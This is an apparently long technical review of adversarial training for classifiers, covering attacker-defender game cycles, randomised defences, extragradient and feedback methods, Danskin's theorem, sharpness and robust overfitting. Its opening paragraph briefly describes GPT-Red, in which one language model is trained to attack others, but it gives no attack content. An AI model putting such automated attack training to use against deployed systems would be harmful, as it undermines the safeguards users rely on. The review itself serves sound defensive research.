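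*GPT-Red* (2026) describes training with much larger models, in which one language model learns to attack several others while they learn to resist it. The paper calls this training "healthy and stable" and reports that the attacker improved and the defenders became more robust to attacks outside the training set. These results are evidence of some progress, but they don't rule out cycles. A direct test for cycles would match attackers and defenders from different stages of training, as Hamm and Mehra did.

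### When players need to randomise

The linear game has an equilibrium in which neither player makes random choices. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that no such equilibrium exists in a game where the attacker receives a small penalty for altering inputs. The penalty can depend on how many inputs the attacker alters or how far it moves them.

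When each altered input carries a penalty, the attacker alters only those it can push across the decision boundary. This removes all examples of the original class from a strip beside the boundary, though the strip may contain some of the other class. The defender's best response is to assign the strip to the other class, which moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer optimal.

Without a penalty for moving inputs, the attacker can move them even when this achieves nothing. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two bell-shaped classes in which the attacker moves every point towards the boundary. The best boundary stays where it was, so this is an equilibrium. The attacker in the linear game also faces no penalty for useless changes, so the two groups' results are compatible.

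*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows how randomising can stop a cycle. In its example, half of the data has the label −1 and sits at position 0. The other half has the label 1 and is split equally between positions −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. Classifier A assigns the label 1 to points below −0.5, and classifier B assigns it to points above 0.5.

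Either classifier alone misclassifies every example under attack. Against A, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0, and A misclassifies the points at 1 even when they aren't moved. The mirror-image attack has the same effect on B.

If the defender chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, the attacker has to guess where to move the points at 0. Moving them to −1 fools only A, and moving them to 1 fools only B, so either choice works half the time. The attacker can still fool both classifiers on the other half of the data by moving those points to 0. The total error is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

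If the attacker always moves the points at 0 to the right, the defender can switch to A and cut the error to 1/2. The attacker then switches to the left, the defender switches to B, and the cycle begins. If the attacker also tosses a coin, A and B both have an error of 3/4, and neither player gains by changing. This is an equilibrium only because the defender is limited to A and B, since a classifier that always answers −1 would have an error of 1/2.

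Meunier and colleagues prove that if both players may randomise, and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, there are pairs of strategies that approximate an equilibrium to any desired accuracy. They also prove that the defender gains nothing by randomising if the loss is convex in the weights and the set of allowed weights is convex, because a single classifier with the average weights does at least as well as a random mixture. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is convex in its weights, but the loss of a deep network is not.

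The practical gains are less certain. Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially and a second on images altered to fool the first, then chose between them at random for each input. On CIFAR-10, this mixture was 55% accurate under a version of PGD adapted to mixtures, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. They predicted this advantage from theory, but Croce and Hein showed that PGD can greatly overstate robustness.

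Meunier and colleagues tested their mixtures with stronger attacks based on the self-adjusting version of PGD. Their mixtures of 18-layer networks beat a single network by just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. They trained each setting only twice and reported the better run, so this small difference is weak evidence that the mixtures are better. Training also took four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

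### Replying to past moves

In fictitious play, each player chooses the best response to all the opponent's past moves, weighted equally. In the game with payoff *xy*, each player then chooses 10 or −10, depending on the sign of their sum. Ge and colleagues show that both players end up choosing each value half the time. The average moves settle at zero, but the individual moves keep jumping between 10 and −10. A model trained this way may therefore work only as a mixture of its past versions.

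They applied the idea to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Each network trained against up to five past versions of its opponent. On CIFAR-10, a standard GAN's Inception score, which measures image quality and variety, rose from 6.16 to 6.63. But the paper also reports a score of 6.72 for a reproduced version of the standard GAN, which would cancel the gain.

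*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) applies fictitious play to image classifiers. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools the model on many images. In each round, the method finds a new perturbation, adds it to a collection and trains the classifier against the whole collection.

The same procedure would stop the cycle in the linear example. Suppose the classifier trains on the pooled data from all past attacks, while each attack targets only the latest weights. If the weight starts out positive, the weak feature's mean in class 1 is −0.01, 0.03, −0.01 and −0.01 under the first four attacks. These values average to zero, so the classifier drops the feature. Later attacks can move the average away from zero, but by less and less as the pool grows.

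Universal perturbations take little memory to store because each round adds only one. Ordinary attacks produce a different change for every image, so one round on CIFAR-10 would add about 154 million values. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes storing all past strategies as prohibitive for medium and large datasets. Keeping only a few recent strategies, as Ge and colleagues did, saves memory but departs from the theory.

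### Looking ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, uses a trial step. Both players take a gradient step, compute their gradients at the new point, then return to where they were and step along those new gradients. In the game with payoff *xy*, this gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\Delta(y_t-\Delta x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\Delta(x_t+\Delta y_t)$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − Δ² + Δ⁴, which is below 1 for any Δ between 0 and 1. With Δ = 0.1, the distance shrinks 145-fold over 1,000 steps, whereas simultaneous gradient steps increase it 145-fold. This requires twice as many gradient computations.

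*RAMPAGE* (2026) tests the extragradient method and a randomised variant on adversarial training, so research on this remedy extends beyond generative models. The test uses logistic regression on a small breast cancer dataset, and it penalises large changes to the inputs instead of limiting them to a fixed budget. This setup is still very different from training deep image classifiers.

Hamm and Mehra look ahead in another way. Their defender takes into account how the attack will change in response to a weight update. For an attack that adds ε times the gradient to the input, they derive a new loss for each attacked image $z_i$:

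$$L(\theta,z_i,y_i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_z L(\theta,z_i,y_i)\|^2$$

The extra term penalizes weights that make the loss very sensitive to the input. In practice the attack was FGSM, although the derivation assumes a step along the raw gradient.

On MNIST, they compared models trained with and without this penalty by their highest error under four FGSM attacks. The penalty lowered this error from 15.7% to 8.5% for a budget of 0.2 and from 35.5% to 22.1% for 0.4, but raised it slightly for 0.3, from 13.0% to 14.4%. With budgets of 0.2 or more, the models trained with the penalty had an error above 95% under a different kind of attack, in which a second neural network learns to produce the changes.

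### Feedback control

Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, treat training as a physical system and try to slow its oscillations with feedback. They describe the players' moves as continuous motion and add two terms to each player's acceleration. One opposes the player's own velocity, as friction would, and the other depends on the opponent's velocity. They prove that the velocities shrink exponentially if the friction is strong enough.

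The conclusion that the players approach the equilibrium doesn't follow, because friction can stop them somewhere else. In the game with payoff *xy*, suppose the players start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, with the velocities that ordinary gradient motion would give. A friction coefficient of 3 satisfies the theorem's condition, and the theorem allows the coupling term to be left out. Without that term, the players come to rest at *x* = 0.9 and *y* = −0.3, far from the equilibrium at zero.

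The algorithm derived from this theory also behaves differently from the continuous system. It computes the feedback from the current gradients, so the friction term only reduces the learning rate. For any positive coupling, the published update rule spirals outwards in the game with payoff *xy*, but it can spiral inwards if the payoff is −*xy*. Its stability therefore depends on the game, so the general guarantee for the continuous system does not carry over to the algorithm.

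The experimental results are better than the theory suggests. Luo and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ada, an image-generating GAN, for seven days and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, their best setting improved the score from 3.37 to 2.91. The score's fluctuation over the last day fell from 0.24 to 0.02, and was at most 0.05 in all nine settings they tried. They also improved the results on photographs of cats and faces. All these experiments used generative models, so they don't show whether the method would stabilize adversarial training of a classifier.

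## Why the loss can keep rising and falling under large steps

Attacking the model afresh before every update removes the cycles that come from fitting an old attack, but the worst-case loss may still not fall, even if every attack is exact. If two inputs tie for the highest loss, lowering the loss on one can raise it on the other. A large step can also move the weights to a point where a different input has the highest loss.

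### What Danskin's theorem says

Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one example, and let *S*(θ) be the set of changes δ that reach it. This set has more than one member when several changes tie. Danskin's theorem gives the slope of φ when the weights move in a direction *d*:

$$D_d\,\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S(\theta)}\; d\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

When several input changes tie for the highest loss, the slope of the worst-case loss in a given direction is the largest of the ordinary loss's slopes for those changes. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) gives the conditions for this rule: the set of allowed changes must be closed and bounded, and the gradient must vary continuously with both the weights and the change.

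If only one change to the image maximizes the loss, the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient that training computes with the attacked image held fixed. A small enough step against this gradient then lowers the worst-case loss.

Mądry and colleagues justified the usual shortcut with a version that does not require a unique worst input. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to this version. The justification therefore needs a unique worst input as well as a differentiable loss.

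The simplest case in Cevher's lecture is the maximum of *w*δ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |*w*|. At *w* = 0, every δ attains this maximum. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so the update makes *w* negative and |*w*| rises.

Zero is already the minimum of |*w*|, so no update could have helped there. With two weights, training can also miss a way down that exists. Suppose that

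$$\varphi(a,b)=\max_{-1\le\delta\le1}(2a\delta+b)=2|a|+b$$

At *a* = 0, the changes δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie, with gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A step against the first gradient, with learning rate α, moves *a* by −2α and *b* by −α. The loss then rises by 4α − α = 3α, however small the step is. A step against the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers the loss by α.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes many worst-case changes and uses them together to find a descent direction.

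### Whether ties matter in practice

An exact tie is a coincidence, since in the example it requires *a* to be exactly zero, but a near-tie is enough for a long step to raise the loss. At *a* = 0.01, the only worst change is δ = 1. A learning rate of 0.001 then lowers the loss by 0.005, while a learning rate of 0.1 takes *a* to −0.19 and raises the loss by 0.26.

Near-ties seem to be common in deep networks. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher presents results showing that attacks on the same image from different starting points produce clearly different changes to it, with similar losses. This agrees with what Mądry's group found.

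The effect on training looks modest so far. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and that robust accuracy rose faster in the early epochs. But these networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalization, a common component that rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch. PGD gave better results on networks with batch normalization and ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. Part of the reason may be that an update that raises the loss on one image can still lower the average loss over a batch of 128.

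### A weight that never settles

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied long steps in a model where the exact attack is known, so an imperfect attack can't be to blame. The model is logistic regression, a linear classifier whose worst-case loss on an example is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the most by which an attack can worsen the score, has a kink wherever a weight is zero.

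For one example with label *y* = 1, gradient descent changes each weight by

$$\alpha\lambda\,\big(x_i-\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Here *m* is the margin, the score that remains after the attack, and the sign of zero is defined as zero. The factor λ is close to 1 when the classifier is badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right.

If a single weight has an input value of 0.1, a budget of 0.25 and a learning rate of 1, and λ stays at 0.5, the weight falls by 0.075 at each step when it is positive and rises by 0.175 when it is negative.

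| Step | Weight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.6969 |
| 2 | −0.025 | 0.6975 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.7045 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.6988 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6931 |

The sequence repeats from step 5. The loss rises in three out of every five steps and is lowest at zero, where the run began. Holding λ fixed makes the cycle exact but barely changes the numbers, because the true λ stays between 0.500 and 0.506 for these weights.

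Every attack in this run is exact and computed against the current weight. The weight keeps crossing zero because the gradient doesn't shrink as the weight approaches the kink. A learning rate of 0.1 makes the swings ten times smaller but doesn't end them.

With one weight, the loss never rises more than about 0.011 above its minimum. A classifier with many weak features has many such weights, and their penalties add up.

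### The direction settles, but the loss may not

Feng and Paudice assume that the training data are robustly linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly under every allowed change. Each full-batch update computes the gradient over the whole training set, so training involves no random sampling.

Their first theorem is that, at any constant learning rate, the direction of the weights (*w* divided by its length) converges to the one with the largest robust margin, where the worst attacked example lies as far as possible on the correct side of the boundary. This direction determines every prediction of a linear classifier. Li and colleagues proved a similar result in 2020, but only for learning rates that shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

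Convergence is slow. The distance from the final direction shrinks in proportion to ln ln *t*/ln *t*, where *t* is the number of steps. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice give a dataset of two examples on which the distance eventually shrinks at this rate, so no faster rate can be proved for all datasets.

The worst-case loss on any such dataset also tends to zero, but a second theorem shows that no fixed number of steps guarantees a low loss on every dataset. For any budget ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps *T* above 64/ε, there is a dataset on which the loss after *T* steps exceeds a positive constant, whatever the learning rate. If training on that dataset continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

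The dataset is a single example with one strong feature of value 2 and 16*T*⁴ weak features, each of value 1/(4*T*²). With ε = 0.25 and *T* = 257, there are about 70 billion weak features, each with a value of about four millionths.

Each weak weight jumps back and forth across zero, as in the table. In the proof, for learning rates above about 0.0045, the strong feature adds at most 1,028α to the margin by step 257, while the weak weights together subtract at least 8,256α. At α = 0.01 the loss is therefore at least 72, up from 0.69 at the start.

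The proof establishes a high loss only for large steps. The constant that holds for every learning rate is ln(1 + ε/192), which is about 0.0013 here, or 0.2% of the starting loss.

The two theorems are compatible because the theorem on direction keeps the dataset fixed as the number of steps grows without limit, while the theorem on loss fixes the number of steps first and then constructs a dataset as a counterexample for that run length. A counterexample for a longer run requires a new dataset with more weak features.

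Both can also hold on one dataset. In the constructed example, the strong weight grows without limit while the weak weights stay within a fixed range, so the weak weights affect the direction less and less. But there are so many of them that when they cross zero, the penalty can still outweigh what the strong feature gained in the same two steps. The rises in the loss get smaller over time because λ shrinks as the margin grows, which makes every step smaller.

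Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 proof by Wu and colleagues that, in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss may rise for a while but after some point only falls. A learning rate proportional to *T* then brings the loss down to order 1/*T*², up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/*T* for a small fixed rate. In ordinary training, then, the large steps that cause temporary oscillation also speed up progress. Adversarial training has no such general guarantee, though a single example with 70 billion tiny features is weak evidence of how often real data cause trouble.

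### Fresh data at every step

Random sampling can also prevent steady progress. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed SGD on linear models, with each update using a new example drawn from bell-shaped distributions. The budget limits the straight-line length of the change to the input, rather than the change to each value separately. As the number of features grows, the random fluctuations average out, and a system of differential equations predicts the learning curve.

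Sabelli shows that, for linear regression with squared error and a single class, no constant learning rate guarantees that SGD moves steadily towards the weights with the lowest expected worst-case loss. Such a rate does exist for ordinary linear regression without label noise.

The formula for the loss suggests why. If the prediction error on an unaltered example is *r*, its worst-case loss is

$$\tfrac12\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2$$

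In the ordinary problem, where ε is zero, the best weights fit every example exactly, so the gradients vanish and the updates stop. With a positive ε, some loss remains even when *r* is zero, so each new example still moves the weights, even when they are already optimal.

This failure is milder than the one in logistic regression. A run that doesn't approach the optimum steadily may still settle. If it does, according to Sabelli, it settles at the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The Polyak step size, an idealised learning rate that adapts to the state of the run, also restores steady progress towards the optimum.

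This analysis follows the run only until it first reaches a point where Danskin's theorem fails to give a gradient, so kinks play little part in it. Feng and Paudice instead analyze training without sampling noise, where the oscillation comes entirely from the kinks.

### Sharpness and the limit on the step size

No formula gives the exact attack on a deep network, so researchers measure the curvature of the training loss instead. Sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction at the current weights. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

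A one-weight loss of *hw*²/2, with curvature *h*, shows how sharpness limits the learning rate. The slope is *hw*, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha h)\,w_t$$

The weight approaches zero if 1 − α*h* lies between −1 and 1, which requires *h* to be below 2/α. With α = 0.01 the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step crosses the minimum and halves the distance to it. At 250, each step also crosses the minimum but ends 1.5 times as far away.

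In a network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that in ordinary full-batch training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/α and then hover around that value. They called this second stage the edge of stability. During this stage, the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods.

### What happens to sharpness under attack

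Feng and Paudice repeated this kind of experiment with adversarial training. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each with between about 290,000 and 850,000 weights. They used squared error loss and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, with all the images in each update. The attack was FGSM with budgets of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

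In ordinary training, sharpness rose to about 2/α and oscillated around it in every case but one, the fully connected network at a learning rate of 0.005. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and reached values far below 2/α. The loss on attacked images fell almost without interruption while sharpness was rising. During the later stage, when sharpness oscillated, the loss also oscillated but kept falling over longer periods.

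The pattern also appeared with PGD, with budgets on the length of the change, on SVHN's house-number images and with 600 or 800 training images, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture or attack. But the experiments differ greatly from usual practice, which combines random batches, cross-entropy loss and a budget of 8/255. Feng and Paudice chose squared error because it shows the edge of stability most clearly in ordinary training.

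Training images that change at every step are not enough to explain the downward trend. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness along ordinary training runs of the convolutional network, using losses in which small random changes to the images replaced the attack. Sharpness behaved much as it does in ordinary training.

The difficulty of the images could also explain the result. A random change usually raises the loss far less than an attack of the same size, so the comparison changed both the difficulty of the images and their dependence on the current weights. Images altered to fool a different network would be a closer match if they raised the loss by about as much as the attack.

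A model with two weights suggests how an attack could lower sharpness. Its prediction for an input *z* is *b*(*a* + *z*), and its only training example has input 0 and target 0. The loss is half the squared error for small errors and grows linearly for large ones.

Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever *a* is zero, even if *b* is large. Training that starts with large weights ends at such a point, where the curvature is *b*², just below 2/α. An attack that shifts the input by up to ε still causes an error of ε|*b*| when *a* is zero, so training keeps reducing *b* until it is also zero. The final curvature is (|*a*| + ε)². Feng and Paudice prove that this is of order α + ε² when the learning rate is small and the run never lands exactly on a kink. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is of order 0.02, compared with about 200 without an attack.

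In this model, *b* is also the sensitivity of the prediction to the input. Adversarial training is meant to reduce this sensitivity, and doing so also flattens the loss. Something similar may happen in deep networks, but Feng and Paudice leave the general mechanism open.

In adversarial training, low measured sharpness doesn't mean that the learning rate is safe, as it normally would. Feng and Paudice, like others who have measured sharpness under attack, hold the attacked images fixed when they compute the curvature, so they miss any kink in the loss where the worst input changes. In the example with one weight, the curvature measured this way never exceeds about 0.031, while the threshold for a learning rate of 1 is 2. The weight still keeps crossing zero, and the loss keeps rising and falling.

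## The slow loss of robustness over later epochs

Robust overfitting is a slow decline in robust test accuracy after a peak partway through a run, while robust training accuracy keeps rising.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this is common. They repeated the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 experiment with ten-step PGD and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. The network's robust error (the share of attacked test images it got wrong) fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

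They found the same pattern on four datasets and with two kinds of budget. The table gives robust test error in per cent.

| Dataset | Budget per pixel value: lowest | Budget per pixel value: final | Budget on total length: lowest | Budget on total length: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
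| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues took networks that others had already trained and trained them further. With the per-pixel budget, the ImageNet error was still changing by several points from one epoch to the next when training ended, so its final figure is approximate.

Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but robustness peaked lower than with sudden cuts to the learning rate and still declined afterwards. Wider networks reached higher peaks but also lost robustness later.

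The finding changed how researchers compare methods. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the unaltered and attacked versions. With the same network and test attack, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3% at its best epoch, lower than the 43.4% published for TRADES. The TRADES result had looked like a clear advance over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the published TRADES code to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

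The usual remedies for overfitting did no better than stopping early. This table gives robust test error on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network.

| Method | Lowest | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
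| 500,000 extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

With early stopping, the final result comes from the epoch that scored best on 1,000 held-out images. Stronger regularization penalties and data augmentation could stop the decline, but only by limiting what the network learned.

With the extra images, which an ordinary classifier had labelled, robust test error swung widely from epoch to epoch instead of climbing steadily, even after the training error had settled. Its spread over the last five epochs was 4.3 points. Combining the extra images with early stopping was the only approach that clearly beat early stopping alone.

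### Memorizing doubtful labels

A standard training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) that such labels are too confident for some attacked images. If a photograph of a cat already looks a little like a dog, its attacked version may lie so close to the boundary between the two classes that no model should be certain about it. Late in training, the network memorizes the confident label anyway, and its robustness on new images falls.

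Networks can memorize this much. Dong and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, and a network trained with TRADES still reproduced almost all of them under attack. Plain PGD training failed to converge on random labels. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to gradients that change abruptly with the weights, by an amount proportional to ε, as in Xiao and colleagues' definition of η. Training converged when they started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually switched to the loss on attacked ones.

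Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting when the perturbation budget was small, which fits the idea that a confident label is still appropriate for a barely altered image. They also trained two networks with different seeds and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, so the networks agreed on which of two random images was harder about 92% of the time. Some images are therefore consistently hard, but this doesn't establish that their labels are too confident or that memorizing them causes the decline.

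Experiments that change the labels or remove images are better evidence. Dong and colleagues used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predictions for each image:

$$p_i\leftarrow 0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f_\theta(x_i)$$

Training then penalizes the squared difference between the prediction on the attacked image and this average, rescaled to sum to 1. If the network's earlier predictions for an image had low confidence, the penalty discourages high confidence later. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in PGD-10 accuracy between the best and last epochs from 7.72 points to 0.96.

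Label smoothing, which softens all labels equally, reduced the drop only to 4.80 points. Co-teaching, in which two networks filter the training images for each other, reduced it to 0.75, though its peak was slightly lower than plain training's. So treating hard images differently seems to matter. But temporal ensembling also steadies the predictions over time, which could help even if no label were doubtful.

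More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a related result for squared error. Suppose the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and a model has an average error of *R* on its unaltered training examples. If its output changes at a rate of at most *L* with the input and the budget is ρ, then

$$\text{robust gap}\ge\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt R+L\rho\big)^2$$

With σ² = 0.04, *R* = 0.01 and *L*ρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. A model whose training error is below the noise level must do worse on new data. This is also true without any attack, and the bound weakens as the attack budget grows, so the bound doesn't explain why adversarial training overfits so much more than ordinary training.

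### A small learning rate and misleading patterns

The labels are the same throughout training, so doubtful labels alone can't explain why the decline starts when the learning rate falls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, offer an explanation for the timing. (This is a different group from Wang, Liu and Gao, who proved the data-dependent bound.)

One explanation treats training as a game in which the network and the attacker can be evenly matched. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit all of the attacker's changes, and robustness stays roughly level. After the learning rate is cut, the network can learn finer boundaries around individual images, so it memorizes the attacked training images.

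The harm comes from non-robust features, because an attack can reverse their link to the label. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat. A network that memorizes this image learns to associate the dog pattern with the label "cat". An attacker can then fool the network on a new image of a dog by strengthening a pattern that dogs already have, which is easier than adding one from another class.

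Robust test accuracy didn't decline when Wang and colleagues never cut the learning rate. A cut started a decline at each epoch they tried, and larger cuts made the decline worse. They also saved attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested them on the network from epoch 150 onwards. The network got fewer than 25% of them right without a cut, but most of them right with one.

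Wang and colleagues' explanation also predicts which test errors should increase after the learning-rate cut. If attacks often made cats look like dogs during training, the model should mistake dogs for cats more often after the cut. Their experiments showed this correlation, which was nearly absent without a cut. However, similar classes are easy to confuse in both directions, so a general loss of robustness might also increase both kinds of error. A sharper test would check whether mistaking dogs for cats increases more than mistaking cats for dogs.

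Robust test accuracy also fell in Xiao and colleagues' experiments with a constant learning rate of 0.01, so the decline doesn't require a learning rate cut. This suggests that a small learning rate matters more than the change from a large one, and that the decline can occur without an earlier balance being lost.

The decline also depends on the strength of the attack. Across budgets from 0 to 20/255, it was largest at around 10/255 and smaller at higher budgets. Wang and colleagues argue that weak attacks produce few non-robust features to memorize, while very strong attacks produce images that are too hard to memorize. They also found that raising the budget only after the learning rate cut reduced the decline, although raising it to 16/255 harmed robustness.

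### Forgetting features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) argues that robust overfitting happens because the network stops using features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", which increases the loss when the label puts all its probability on "car". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have.

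To measure this, Wei and colleagues use the network's last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products to get a class score. For each class, they average the lists of products from attacked test images, then compute the cosine similarity between the averages for each pair of classes. Their score is the sum of the positive similarities, which can't exceed 90 for ten classes because there are 90 ordered pairs.

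The table shows this score and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three training budgets.

| Budget | Similarity, best epoch | Similarity, last epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Similarity also fell on CIFAR-100, on Tiny-ImageNet and in a vision transformer. It barely changed with a budget of 2/255, or when the network learned from another network's softer predictions. These are correlations, and lost robustness might lower similarity, because Wei and colleagues measure similarity on attacked images.

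They also prove that adversarial training can discard useful shared features in a simple linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it and is zero elsewhere. Features of a single class all get weight $w_1$ and shared features all get weight $w_2$. The loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, under the worst attack, plus a penalty on the squared weights. Without the penalty, its expected value works out as

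$$-w_1(\mu-2\varepsilon)-w_2\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\varepsilon\Big)$$

The extra term σ/√π arises because each class has two shared features, and each feature helps distinguish it from a different rival class. The loss depends only on the stronger rival, so only the smaller of the two features matters, and on average it is σ/√π below μ.

With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the first bracket is 0.2 and the second is about −0.08. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero. But under attack, the correct class scores higher than a given wrong class about 71% of the time when the two weights are equal, and only 66% of the time when $w_2$ is zero.

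This theorem describes a different problem from robust overfitting. In the theorem, a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on the same distribution, so even unlimited data wouldn't help. In robust overfitting, the loss on new images rises while the training loss falls, and extra data can prevent this. Wei and colleagues' verbal explanation still fits robust overfitting, because extra data keeps the training loss higher, but their proof doesn't cover it.

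### What would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that softer labels will help, so an improvement from softening doesn't help to choose between them. Softening makes doubtful labels less wrong, weakens the false link between dog patterns and "cat", and reduces the pressure to drop shared features.

The decline hardly changes with the budget when measured as a share of the network's best accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' table, it is about 11% at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255. The absolute decline shrinks above 10/255, even though larger budgets should make more labels doubtful, but accuracy also starts lower at these budgets.

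Strengthening the attack only after the learning-rate cut is a better test. A stronger attack should make the labels more doubtful, so if doubtful labels were the main cause, the decline in robustness should get worse. Wang and colleagues found that the decline was smaller, which supports their explanation. This result could still fit the doubtful-label explanation if the network was no longer able to memorize the labels.

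One could test the role of labels directly by using a separate network to identify the hardest images and softening only their labels, leaving the learning rate and attack unchanged. A control run would soften the same number of labels, chosen at random. If doubtful labels matter, softening the labels of the hardest images should reduce the loss of robustness much more.

Checking which classes the model confuses could test the role of shared features. Losing the wheel feature should make cars easier to confuse with frogs or birds, which don't have wheels. Wang and colleagues' explanation instead predicts that if the model earlier mistook training examples of class A for class B, it will later mistake B for A more often. These errors are probably mostly between similar classes. A method that preserved shared features without softening labels would provide stronger evidence than either pattern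 of errors.

More than one explanation may be right. A small learning rate could let the network memorize doubtful labels, perhaps partly by dropping shared features. PGD's sign step could contribute too, since Tian and Mao's smoother steps reduced the gap, though they also weakened the attack.

### Swings in single classes

Average robust accuracy can stay level while the accuracy of individual classes changes. If a small shift in the boundary between cats and dogs raises robust accuracy on cats by ten points and lowers it on dogs by ten, the average over the CIFAR-10 classes stays the same.

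Some classes are also much less robust than others throughout training. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked the robustness of each class on six datasets. The largest gaps between classes reached 40 to 50 points on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On ImageNet, the gap grew to 80 points during training. *GF-Score* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the differences as systematic rather than random.

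Researchers who report class accuracies also have to allow for these swings. *DAFA* (2024), which presents a method for strengthening weak classes, notes that accuracy on individual classes varies more than average accuracy. It therefore averages each result over the last five epochs of three runs, or 15 models. If each result came from one model at one epoch, a method could seem to help the weakest class just because training ended when accuracy on that class happened to be high.

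Wei and others proposed Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training (CFA) in 2023 to reduce the imbalance during training. CFA adjusts the attack settings for each class and changes how training averages the weights (*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, 2025). According to *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), it makes the weakest class more robust while maintaining average performance. *DAFA* uses CFA's version of weight averaging.

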